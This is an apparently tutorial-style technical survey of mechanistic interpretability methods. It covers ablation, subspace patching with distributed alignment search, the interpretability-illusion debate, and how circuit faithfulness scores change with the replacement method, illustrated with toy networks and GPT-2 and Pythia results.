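The intact scores are 3 and −1 in both rows. Zeroing the component makes the model read every date as day-first in the first row and as month-first in the second. Replacing the component's output with its mean gives a score of 1 in both rows, the average of the intact scores. The component supplies the same information in each row, so the opposite results of zeroing come entirely from its constant part.

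The paper proves that zeroing leaves both inputs at this average score only if the removed contributions average to zero over the pair and no difference remains elsewhere. It also gives tolerances within which both inputs still follow the same branch. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, only about one pair in ten met these tolerances, but about four times as many collapsed. The theory assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, which is false when an MLP takes an attention head's output as input. Across 39 ablations, the theory predicted the edited network less well where this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83).

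On a test with equal numbers of day-first and month-first dates, a collapsed model would get 50% right, which looks like guessing. Scoring the two formats separately would give 100% for day-first dates and 0% for month-first dates, showing that the model can still read dates but no longer responds to the label.

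## Subspace patching and effects the network does not normally produce

Subspace patching sets a state's component along a direction to the value it takes on another input, rather than to zero as projection does, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Researchers use it to test whether a direction carries a particular variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. If the output changes as it would for the other value of the variable, they usually conclude that the network stores the variable along that direction. But the patch may have changed the output by activating a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

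### How distributed alignment search chooses a direction

Let h be a component's activation on the base input, h′ its activation on a source input, and v a vector of length 1. Ordinary activation patching replaces h with h′. Patching along v gives

h* = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

To patch a larger subspace, a researcher adds one such term for each of several directions at right angles.

A network has a limited number of components but infinitely many directions, so researchers usually search for a direction by optimisation. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023.

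1. The researcher collects pairs of inputs and states, for each pair, what the model should output if the patch swaps the variable.
2. The method starts from a random direction, patches each pair along it, and compares the outputs with the stated ones.
3. Gradient descent rotates the direction to make the stated outputs more likely. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. The researcher tests the final direction on new pairs. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model gives the stated output.

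The search sees only outputs, so nothing in it favours the pathway that the network normally uses.

### A patch that drives a silent unit

A subspace patch needs two things to work, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The two inputs must differ along the direction, and a change along it must affect the output. They show that a direction can get these properties from two unrelated sources. Their example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden units and adds them up with different weights:

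h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x because unit h₃ passes the input through to it. Unit h₁ also carries the input but has no effect on the output, so the paper calls it disconnected. Unit h₂ could change the output but is always 0, so the paper calls it dormant.

Now we patch the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the sum of the first two units, from the input 5 into the input 1. The component along v is 5/√2 on the source and 1/√2 on the base, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

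| Patched part | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along v has the same effect on the output as patching h₃. The difference in h₁ sets the size of the edit, but half of the edit is applied to h₂, which no input activates. Patching h₁ and h₂ together leaves the output unchanged, because each then takes its own value from the source, where h₂ is also inactive.

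The patch moves the dormant unit most when v is an equal mix of the two units. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the dormant unit moves by cos α · sin α times the difference between the inputs, and this product is largest at 45°.

### A direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the IOI circuit. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that read their signal, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

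This MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. These dimensions form the null space of its output matrix, and the directions orthogonal to them form the row space.

The researchers used DAS to find a direction for name order in the neuron activations at the last token. They patched between prompts that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first, and tested the direction on a new sentence template with new names, objects and places. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream after layer 8, where they replaced the row space with the directions that the name movers' queries can read.

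| Patched part | Average fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space component | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthens the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removes nearly half the logit difference. Removing the direction's null-space component eliminates most of this effect, although that component does nothing by itself. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test.

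Other tests support the same conclusion. The null-space component distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space component did, which matches the contrast between h₁ and h₂. Before the patch, the MLP's output differed little between name orders along the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. After the patch, the difference was large and had the opposite sign. Subspaces of 100 dimensions also showed the illusion, with a fall of 62%.

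The most informative test used an MLP with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about names. The researchers trained a direction in its activations and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The logit difference fell even more than with the real layer's direction. DAS's success here depends more on the layer's position in the network than on what the layer has learned.

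They therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. The neurons encode much of the information passing through the stream, and the output matrix can write in any direction of the stream. An optimiser can find a direction that connects this information to the output, even if the layer never makes that connection itself.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

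The argument that the MLP direction is illusory has two premises about the experiment and one about what counts as an explanation.

1. Patching the direction shifts the output towards the answer for the other name order.
2. Most of the shift disappears without the direction's null-space component.
3. A direction that owes its effect to its null-space component does not carry the variable in the network's own computation.
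4. Therefore this direction does not carry name order in GPT-2 small, although the patch suggests that it does.

The main dispute is over the third premise. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs move a layer's activations in some set of directions, and nothing makes those directions orthogonal to the null space, so even a correct direction will usually have a null-space component. They regard the effect as a fact about the network's geometry, and would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure.

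They support this with the three-unit network. The direction of h₃, the unit the network uses to compute its output, splits into a null-space component (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space component (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the row-space component from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

This calculation depends on the vector's length. The row-space component is about 0.45 long, but patching a subspace requires a vector of length 1. When the component is rescaled to (0, 2, 1)/√5, the output is 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the test look worse, but here it removes their counterexample.

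The test also fails, with or without rescaling, to single out the illusory direction v in the network that illustrates the illusion. The output depends on only one direction, so the row-space component of v also points along (0, 2, 1), and patching it also gives 5. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ only 20%. In GPT-2 small, the row space has 768 dimensions, so the result can depend on the direction tested, and the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the one in the residual stream.

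The reply also questions the division into disconnected and dormant parts. Along the directions v, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and h₃, the network's output is

y = x − x + x

Patching v replaces only the first x, so the output becomes x′ − x + x = x′. No direction is dormant in this description, and v is one of two active pathways that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in their small network. They give another set of axes in which v carries the input to the output, a second direction is disconnected and a third is dormant.

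For GPT-2 small, they answer that attention heads and MLP layers are sensible units of explanation because they do different kinds of work. The equivalent change of axes would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the outputs of other components. They also think it unlikely that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains strong pathways that cancel almost exactly. Some components do oppose one another, as negative name movers do, but that is partial cancellation between a few heads. The random-weight experiment is a stronger reply, because DAS succeeded even though there was no learned pathway to find.

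The first premise is also in dispute. The patch produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any structure. They note that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction while the probabilities barely change. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half.

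That example differs greatly from the IOI results. With a typical logit difference of 3.3, the right name is about 27 times as probable as the wrong one, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference reduces that ratio to about six. Low accuracy is also weak evidence that a component carries none of the signal. In the reply's own experiments, patching a direction in any single head of layer 8 scored 0%, even for head 8.6, which is one of the S-inhibition heads. Several components share the signal, so patching one of them rarely flips the answer.

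Another criticism concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues studied factual recall and found directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL that make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so, as the reply says, the direction may only return the source's answer. This rules out any claim that the direction represents location in general, but it also shows how easily a search can find a direction that produces the desired output.

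Geiger co-wrote both the reply and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the original paper. Its abstract still refers to illusions, but attributes them to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a pathway that is active only when the network is edited belongs in an explanation of the network.

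### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching the learned direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole stream lowered it by only 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use computer-checked proofs to explain when patching part of a state has a larger effect than patching all of it.

Let Δ = h′ − h be the change in the state between the two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which says how strongly the score responds to each entry of the state. To first order, meaning that the response is close to linear over the change,

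effect of patching along d = (d·Δ)(d·w)

effect of patching the whole state = Δ·w

For any complete set of perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction separately add up to the effect of patching them all together. In the three-unit network, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). The formulas are exact because this network is linear.

| Direction | d·Δ | d·w | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
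| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 2√2 | √2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 2√2 | −√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 4 | 1 | +4 |
| Whole state | | | +4 |

A part can exceed the whole only if the remaining directions together move the output back. The illusory direction in the table merely equals the whole, but others exceed it. The largest effect comes from the direction halfway between Δ and w, and it is

½(Δ·w + |Δ||w|)

Here that is about 8.3, so the output becomes 9.3 instead of 5. This direction has a larger effect than h₃ because it leaves out the parts of the change that lower the output, not because it isolates x any better.

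The maximum effect of patching a subspace is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state, where θ is the angle between Δ and w. If Δ and w point the same way, patching a subspace can't have a larger effect than patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last layer of real models on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole-state effect.

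At 90° the whole-state effect is zero but the maximum is not. For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), only the first entry changes, but the output depends only on the second. Patching the whole state therefore has no effect, while patching along (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of ½. This direction again mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one, so the illusion is one end of a continuous range.

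### Changing only the training objective

The network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines which effect in that range DAS produces. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which falls with any increase in the probability of the source's answer, however large the effect already is.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, sentiment and IOI. They first patched the output of the last layer at the last position. Everything that affects the next token passes through this state, so patching all of it has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this effect T. They trained DAS with different objectives, starting from the same directions each time.

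| Objective | Effect of the learned direction |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | median of 1.64 to 3.00 T, depending on the model |
| Match the source run's next-token probabilities | median of 0.91 to 1.06 T, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at T | median of 3.0% away from T |

With cross-entropy, the effect was reliably above T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Only the objective changed between runs, so most of the excess must come from the objective. The excess remains on new pairs because the same geometry holds for them.

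They repeated the comparison in six smaller models at 18,221 sites, where each site is one region of a sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect although whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small (median 0.04 T), but one in ten exceeded 0.43 T.

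Much of the excess involves attention. In one task, the model judges a movie from a review such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, patching the whole state had an effect of 0.09 T, while patching the learned direction had an effect of 0.86 T. When the researchers froze later attention weights at their values from the base input, the direction's effect fell to 0.09 T. The patch had worked by making the last position attend more to the verb. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect.

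Using T as the target for the squared error did not solve the problem inside the network, where one site normally produces only part of T. The learned effect was too large by a median of 0.09 T. When the researchers instead used each site's whole-state effect as the target, the learned effect was close to it. This confirms that a learned effect follows its target, but a direction can have an effect of the right size and still be the wrong direction. For example, v is the wrong direction in the three-unit network, yet its effect matches the whole-state effect exactly.

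### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report the effect of every learned subspace patch beside the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it cannot be fitted to the desired output.

1. Patch the whole state at the site, alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and take the larger effect that the site contributes.
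2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not count the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention to see how much of the effect depends on it. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

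Using this reference changes the interpretation of published rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by how strongly their patches change the output, gives DAS a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times the score of whole-state patching, depending on model size, which had looked like better localisation. When CausalGym also subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS beats whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

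In GPT-2 small, the check finds an excess effect for both the MLP direction (46.7% against −8%) and the residual-stream direction (140.7% against 123.6%). Yet Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the residual-stream direction is part of the circuit, since it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. An excess therefore means that the effect overstates the network's own use of the direction, though the direction may still be roughly right. Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream because every update to a position passes through it. This makes a dormant pathway less likely, but the objective can still inflate the effect.

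A site may be used even if its whole-state effect is near zero, because another site may be enough to produce the answer, as in the network y = max(a, b). The first step catches some of these cases, but not those that involve three or more regions. The whole-state reference does not depend on the training objective, but it can still produce effects of its own, because replacing only some positions can create a mismatched state. In Pythia 410M, patching just the adjective and the verb moved the sentiment answer by 120% to 122% of T, more than replacing the entire input did.

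Checking the size of the edit cannot replace this comparison. Patching along d changes the state by (d·Δ)d, which can never be longer than Δ, the natural change between the two inputs. In the three-unit network, the natural change is (4, 0, 4), with a length of 5.7. The illusory edit is (2, 2, 0), with a length of only 2.8, but it still drives a unit that no input activates. A subspace patch can therefore cause what Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence without any unusually large activation.

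### What a successful subspace patch shows

A successful subspace patch shows that the two inputs differ along the direction and that later layers respond to a change along it. But the part of the direction that differs between the inputs may not be the part that later layers respond to. In that case, the network may never use the direction to pass the variable on.

This may not matter to someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues show that patches along one direction correspond closely to edits made with ROME, a fact-editing method that makes a small change to one MLP layer's output matrix. Earlier researchers had found that such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. A dormant pathway would explain this, because the edit can create the route through which it works. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the layer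 stored the fact.

A claim about how the network normally computes needs evidence from runs without the patch. Researchers can check which components write to the patched direction on ordinary inputs, whether those components already belong to the circuit, and whether later components read what they write. Evidence of this kind supports the direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream, but there is little evidence for the one in the layer 8 MLP beyond the effect of the patch.

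## Circuit faithfulness scores and how they change with the intervention

Researchers usually test a whole circuit by replacing the activations outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues used this method and reported a score of 87% for the IOI circuit. The score depends heavily on the method of replacement, and even a perfect score would support only some of the claims people make about circuits.

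### Four claims about a circuit

The statement that 26 heads carry out indirect object identification can mean any of the following.

- The circuit is sufficient: the model still picks the right name when everything else is ablated.
- The circuit is necessary: the model fails without it.
- Each head does its named job in the intact model, such as detecting the repeated name.
- Nothing outside the circuit matters for the behaviour, even as a backup.

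If nothing outside the circuit matters, the circuit must be both sufficient and necessary, but the reverse doesn't follow. In the network y = max(a, b) with both components at 1, either component alone is sufficient to produce the output, so neither is necessary.

To score these claims, let m(S) be the average logit difference (or another measure of performance) when the components in S run normally and all others take replacement values. M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ means that everything is replaced. The normalised faithfulness score is

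faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The normalised faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit does as well as the intact model and 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated one. Wang and colleagues' 87% is a simpler ratio, m(C)/m(M), which divides the circuit's score by the intact model's. The intact model's logit difference is 3.56, so the circuit alone reaches about 3.10. The two measures differ when a fully ablated model still scores above zero. For example, if a model must choose among three sports, guessing gives 33% accuracy. If the circuit has 67% accuracy and the intact model has 100%, the simple ratio is 67% but the normalised score is about 50%.

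For completeness, Wang and colleagues remove the same subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the full network, and compare what is left:

incompleteness(K) = |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

In a complete circuit, this gap is small for every K. When K is empty, the gap measures faithfulness, meaning how far the circuit's score is above or below the full network's. When K is the entire circuit, the gap is the difference between a fully ablated network and one that has lost only the circuit, which tests whether the circuit is necessary.

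The whole network is always faithful and complete, so a further score has to penalise unneeded parts. Wang and colleagues require each component v to make a difference after the removal of at least one subset K of the others:

minimality(v) = the largest value of |m(C∖K) − m(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| over all K that exclude v

Suppose a network has components p = 2, q = 1, r = 1.5 and d = 0.5, and outputs max(p, r) + q − d. Ablating a component sets it to zero. A researcher proposes the circuit {p, q}.

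| Removed from both (K) | Score of the circuit | Score of the full network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| p | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| q | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| p and q | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Faithfulness is 3/2.5, or 120%. Both components pass the minimality test, since removing p from the circuit lowers the score by 2 and removing q lowers it by 1. But the network keeps 40% of its score without them, so the circuit isn't fully necessary, and the gap of 1 when p is removed suggests that the circuit is missing the backup r. If the researcher adds r, the gap falls to 0.5, the contribution of d, for every K. Removing r from the new circuit changes nothing while p is present, but lowers the score by 1.5 after p is removed, so r passes the minimality test too.

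Papers define "faithfulness" and "minimality" differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses "faithfulness" for the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, and "minimality" for the share of all edges that the circuit keeps. That share measures only size, so a small circuit can still contain unnecessary edges.

### Scores and named roles

None of these scores shows whether a head performs the function attributed to it. To test this, a researcher has to change the variable the head supposedly carries and check whether the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran this test on two IOI circuits, each with 95% accuracy.

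One circuit came from an ordinary search of GPT-2 small and had 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues named. The other came from a modified copy of the model. Senthil Kumar repeatedly removed the copy's least important edges and trained a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's predictions through the remaining edges. This "condensed" circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of those 26.

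Patching the connections from S-inhibition heads to name movers changed the answer as predicted on 93.0% of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the ordinary circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified model. With random connections, the rate was at most 4%. These results support the published account, but the rate differs widely between the condensed and ordinary circuits, which a sufficiency test would score equally. The rate may be lower in the unmodified model because other connections still carry the original signal. The name movers' outputs gave the predicted answer at least 98.5% of the time in all three cases, so that part of the account depends less on the choice of circuit.

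### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues studied how faithfulness scores depend on method, covering more variations than Zhang and Nanda's earlier comparison of patching methods. They describe an ablation experiment in terms of six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features |
| What the edit replaces | a component's whole output, one edge, or one full path from input to output |
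| Replacement value | zero, mean, value on another input, noise |
| Token positions | all, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | destroy the behaviour in a normal run, or restore it in an altered run |
| Parts edited | the circuit, or everything outside it |

Among seven earlier studies that they compared, no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices combine into four tests, each with a different expected result for a correct circuit.

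| Prompt | Parts replaced | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | everything outside the circuit | the behaviour remains |
| Original | the circuit | the behaviour disappears |
| Altered | the circuit, with original values | the behaviour returns |
| Altered | everything outside the circuit, with original values | the behaviour stays absent |

Researchers use both the first and the third test as evidence of sufficiency, but the third is more lenient. When a researcher restores the circuit's components in an altered run, other components can receive the restored values and pass them on, so information can reach the output along edges that the circuit leaves out. Running the original prompt with every edge outside the circuit replaced blocks those routes.

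### The 87% score for the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with their means, taken at each token position over about seven three-name prompts per template. They kept each circuit head only at the positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues changed parts of this procedure and rescored the same circuit.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well above 100% |
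| Resample instead of using means | lower, though reliably so only for whole heads |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | lower |
| Use a larger set of prompts for the means | steadily higher |
| Test only prompts that begin "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John", where "Mary" is the answer | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

The result for edges casts the most doubt on the circuit. Wang and colleagues specified which heads pass information to which, so a test that keeps only those connections matches their hypothesis more closely than one that keeps whole heads, yet its score is further from 100%.

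The size of the averaging set probably affects the score because a mean over a few prompts still carries traces of the particular names in them, and these traces fade as the set grows. A researcher who used seven prompts per template instead of 50 would publish a different score while making the same claim about the model.

The order of averaging and dividing matters because the intact model's logit difference is close to zero on some prompts. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found faithfulness scores for individual prompts in the tens of thousands of percent.

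Even among the middle half of the prompts, faithfulness scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

They found similar sensitivity in a circuit that completes Python docstrings, the notes that describe a function's arguments, in a four-layer model without MLPs. Heimersheim and Janiak, who discovered the circuit, had tested it by resampling whole components. They might have trusted it much less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had replaced edges with means. Scores were also low when the test kept components only at the circuit's stated token positions, so much of those components' contribution must come from other positions.

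### Scores above 100%

A circuit scores above 100% if the parts outside it lower the score on balance, as d did in the example above, because replacing them removes that effect. Some replacement values also push the output towards the right answer, and the final normalisation may scale up what remains.

Senthil Kumar measured normalised recovery of 0.53 to 1.25 in an earlier set of circuits that treated each attention or MLP layer as one component. In a separate set of circuits for subject–verb agreement, median accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 76.4% for the original models. Senthil Kumar suggests that the circuits did better because patching closes pathways that would otherwise interfere with the model's predictions. A circuit that is more accurate than its model gets some cases right that the model gets wrong, so it explains those mistakes poorly.

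A score of exactly 100% can hide the same problem. Suppose a circuit contributes 2, a helper outside it adds 1, and an opponent outside it subtracts 1. The circuit alone produces 2, the same as the full network. The completeness test shows no gap either, because the helper and the opponent cancel each other out no matter which part of the circuit the researcher removes. Only ablating them separately would show that the circuit is missing two components that matter.

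### Keeping components or keeping edges

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two ways of keeping a circuit in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to copy from a random sequence. The model reads five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, then has to produce the target. An automated search removed edges one at a time if resampling them barely changed the model's predictions.

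*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits in two ways. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, which is close to the usual practice of keeping whole components. The two scores differed most for the core of edges shared by all of a model's circuits. In Pythia 1.4B, this core had 12.4% accuracy at edge level but 97.4% at source level, so source-level evaluation alone would make it look nearly complete.

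Keeping only the listed edges raised the score for the IOI circuit but lowered it here. Neither method always gives the higher score, because extra edges raise it if they carry missing information and lower it if they work against the answer.

The replacement value made an even larger difference. At edge level, the full circuits had an average accuracy of 88% to 96% under resampling in the four larger models. Under mean ablation, accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across all five models. Under zero ablation, it was at most 0.5% in models with 410 million parameters or more. Source-level evaluation of the same models gave 35% to 90%. Zeroing most of the edges removes constants that later layers depend on, while source-level evaluation leaves many of those constants in place.

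The design of the altered prompts may explain the gap between resampling and means. These prompts differ from the originals only in the second copy of the five tokens, so edges outside the circuit still carry the target token's identity after resampling. The circuit only has to determine that this token comes next. A mean over many sequences also removes the target's identity from those edges, so the circuit has to carry it. A search under resampling can leave out some of the edges needed to do so.

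### An advantage that depends on the replacement

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly tested whether circuits specialise in common or rare words. It extracted circuits separately from four word-frequency bands and from a mixed sample, three times each, for a total of 75 circuits. The circuits from different bands contained different edges.

To test whether the differences between the bands' circuits matter, the paper added the edges found only in one band's circuit to each model's shared core and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. The table shows how many percentage points larger the gain was on that band than on the others.

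| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia 160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia 1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

The paper attributes the advantage to resampling because it is not significant under mean ablation and mostly disappears under zero ablation.

The table supports this conclusion less than the significance tests suggest. In the three largest models, the advantage is two to four times as large under mean ablation as under resampling. It misses significance because the measurements vary more, not because it has disappeared. Under zero ablation, those three models get almost nothing right, so no advantage could appear. Pythia 160M is the only model in which the circuits still partly work but the advantage is absent. When the paper repeats the test on subject–verb agreement,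 it warns that significance under one replacement but not another doesn't establish a difference between them. A direct comparison on that task found no reliable difference.

The size of the gains on other bands is better evidence against specialisation. Under resampling, these gains were 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the edges' own band. As a check, the same procedure detected real specialisation in small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, where edges found for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

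### Replacing most of a network or a small part of it

Scores for Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits similarly depend on the replacement values. The method tests the circuits by giving every closed edge its value from a matched, altered prompt. In this test, the final circuits for the docstring task in Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B were 97% to 100% accurate. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma 3 1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.92.

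Guessing among the four argument names would score 0.25. A score of zero means the ablated network consistently picks a wrong name, so mean ablation has done more than remove information. The evidence covers one task, and the circuits tested with mean ablation differ in size from the final ones. But Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from unmodified models with a comparable share of edges closed. Circuits that withstood other replacements generally kept most of the network.

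Results vary much less when researchers remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching. A task's circuit contained the components selected in at least half of the examples. It built circuits of individual MLP neurons in the same way.

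It proposes two further properties that a circuit should have. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task. The measure is reuse, the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

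Necessity is the accuracy lost by removing the circuit minus the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size and type, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The table gives results for two ways of computing attribution scores, EAP-IG and RelP, with gaps in percentage points.

| Circuit | Median reuse | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap, zero | Gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
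| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but not consistent. The necessity and specificity results hold under mean ablation. For component circuits, the accuracy losses under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks. Reuse can't change with the replacement, because it is measured by comparing lists of selected parts, without ablation.

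Because component circuits have low specificity, a high necessity score is weak evidence about a particular task. Removing an MLP layer may ruin addition because it damages the model's performance generally. Neuron circuits are also necessary only on average, since removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

Zero and mean ablation probably agree partly because these edits replace only a small part of the network. A sufficiency test replaces nearly all of it, so the surviving components receive mostly artificial input, and faults in the replacement values can disrupt the computation in many places. The search method mattered more here than the replacement. Necessity for component circuits was five times as high with EAP-IG as with RelP, and the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (0.23, where 1 means identical) than EAP-IG's circuits for different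 tasks (0.56).

### Unreliable scores or different tasks

One interpretation of this variation is that faithfulness scores are unreliable. The best evidence is that they change with choices unrelated to the model's task, such as the number of prompts used to compute a mean or whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Scores also vary between prompts, which suggests that a good average may come from errors that cancel out.

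Even with a fixed method, there may be no single correct circuit. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its search in Pythia 1.4B on new samples from the same band, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on the sample used to find it.

Miller and colleagues favour another interpretation, in which each intervention defines a different task and so has a different correct circuit. Their best evidence comes from a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because it was compiled with Tracr. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only token positions. These are the same on every input, so resampling the edge changes nothing, but zeroing it removes information that the head needs. The edge therefore belongs in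 the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

Earlier researchers tested three automated search methods on this model and concluded that all three missed part of the circuit. This apparent failure came from a mismatch between two definitions of the task. The searches used resampling or an approximation to it, but the list of correct edges assumed zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the list of correct edges for resampling instead, and adapted two of the methods to work with edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

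The two interpretations imply different results, so experiments can help distinguish them. If a researcher keeps the intervention fixed and draws a new averaging set of the same size, any change in the score is sampling noise. A difference in score between interventions needs further explanation only if it is clearly larger than this noise.

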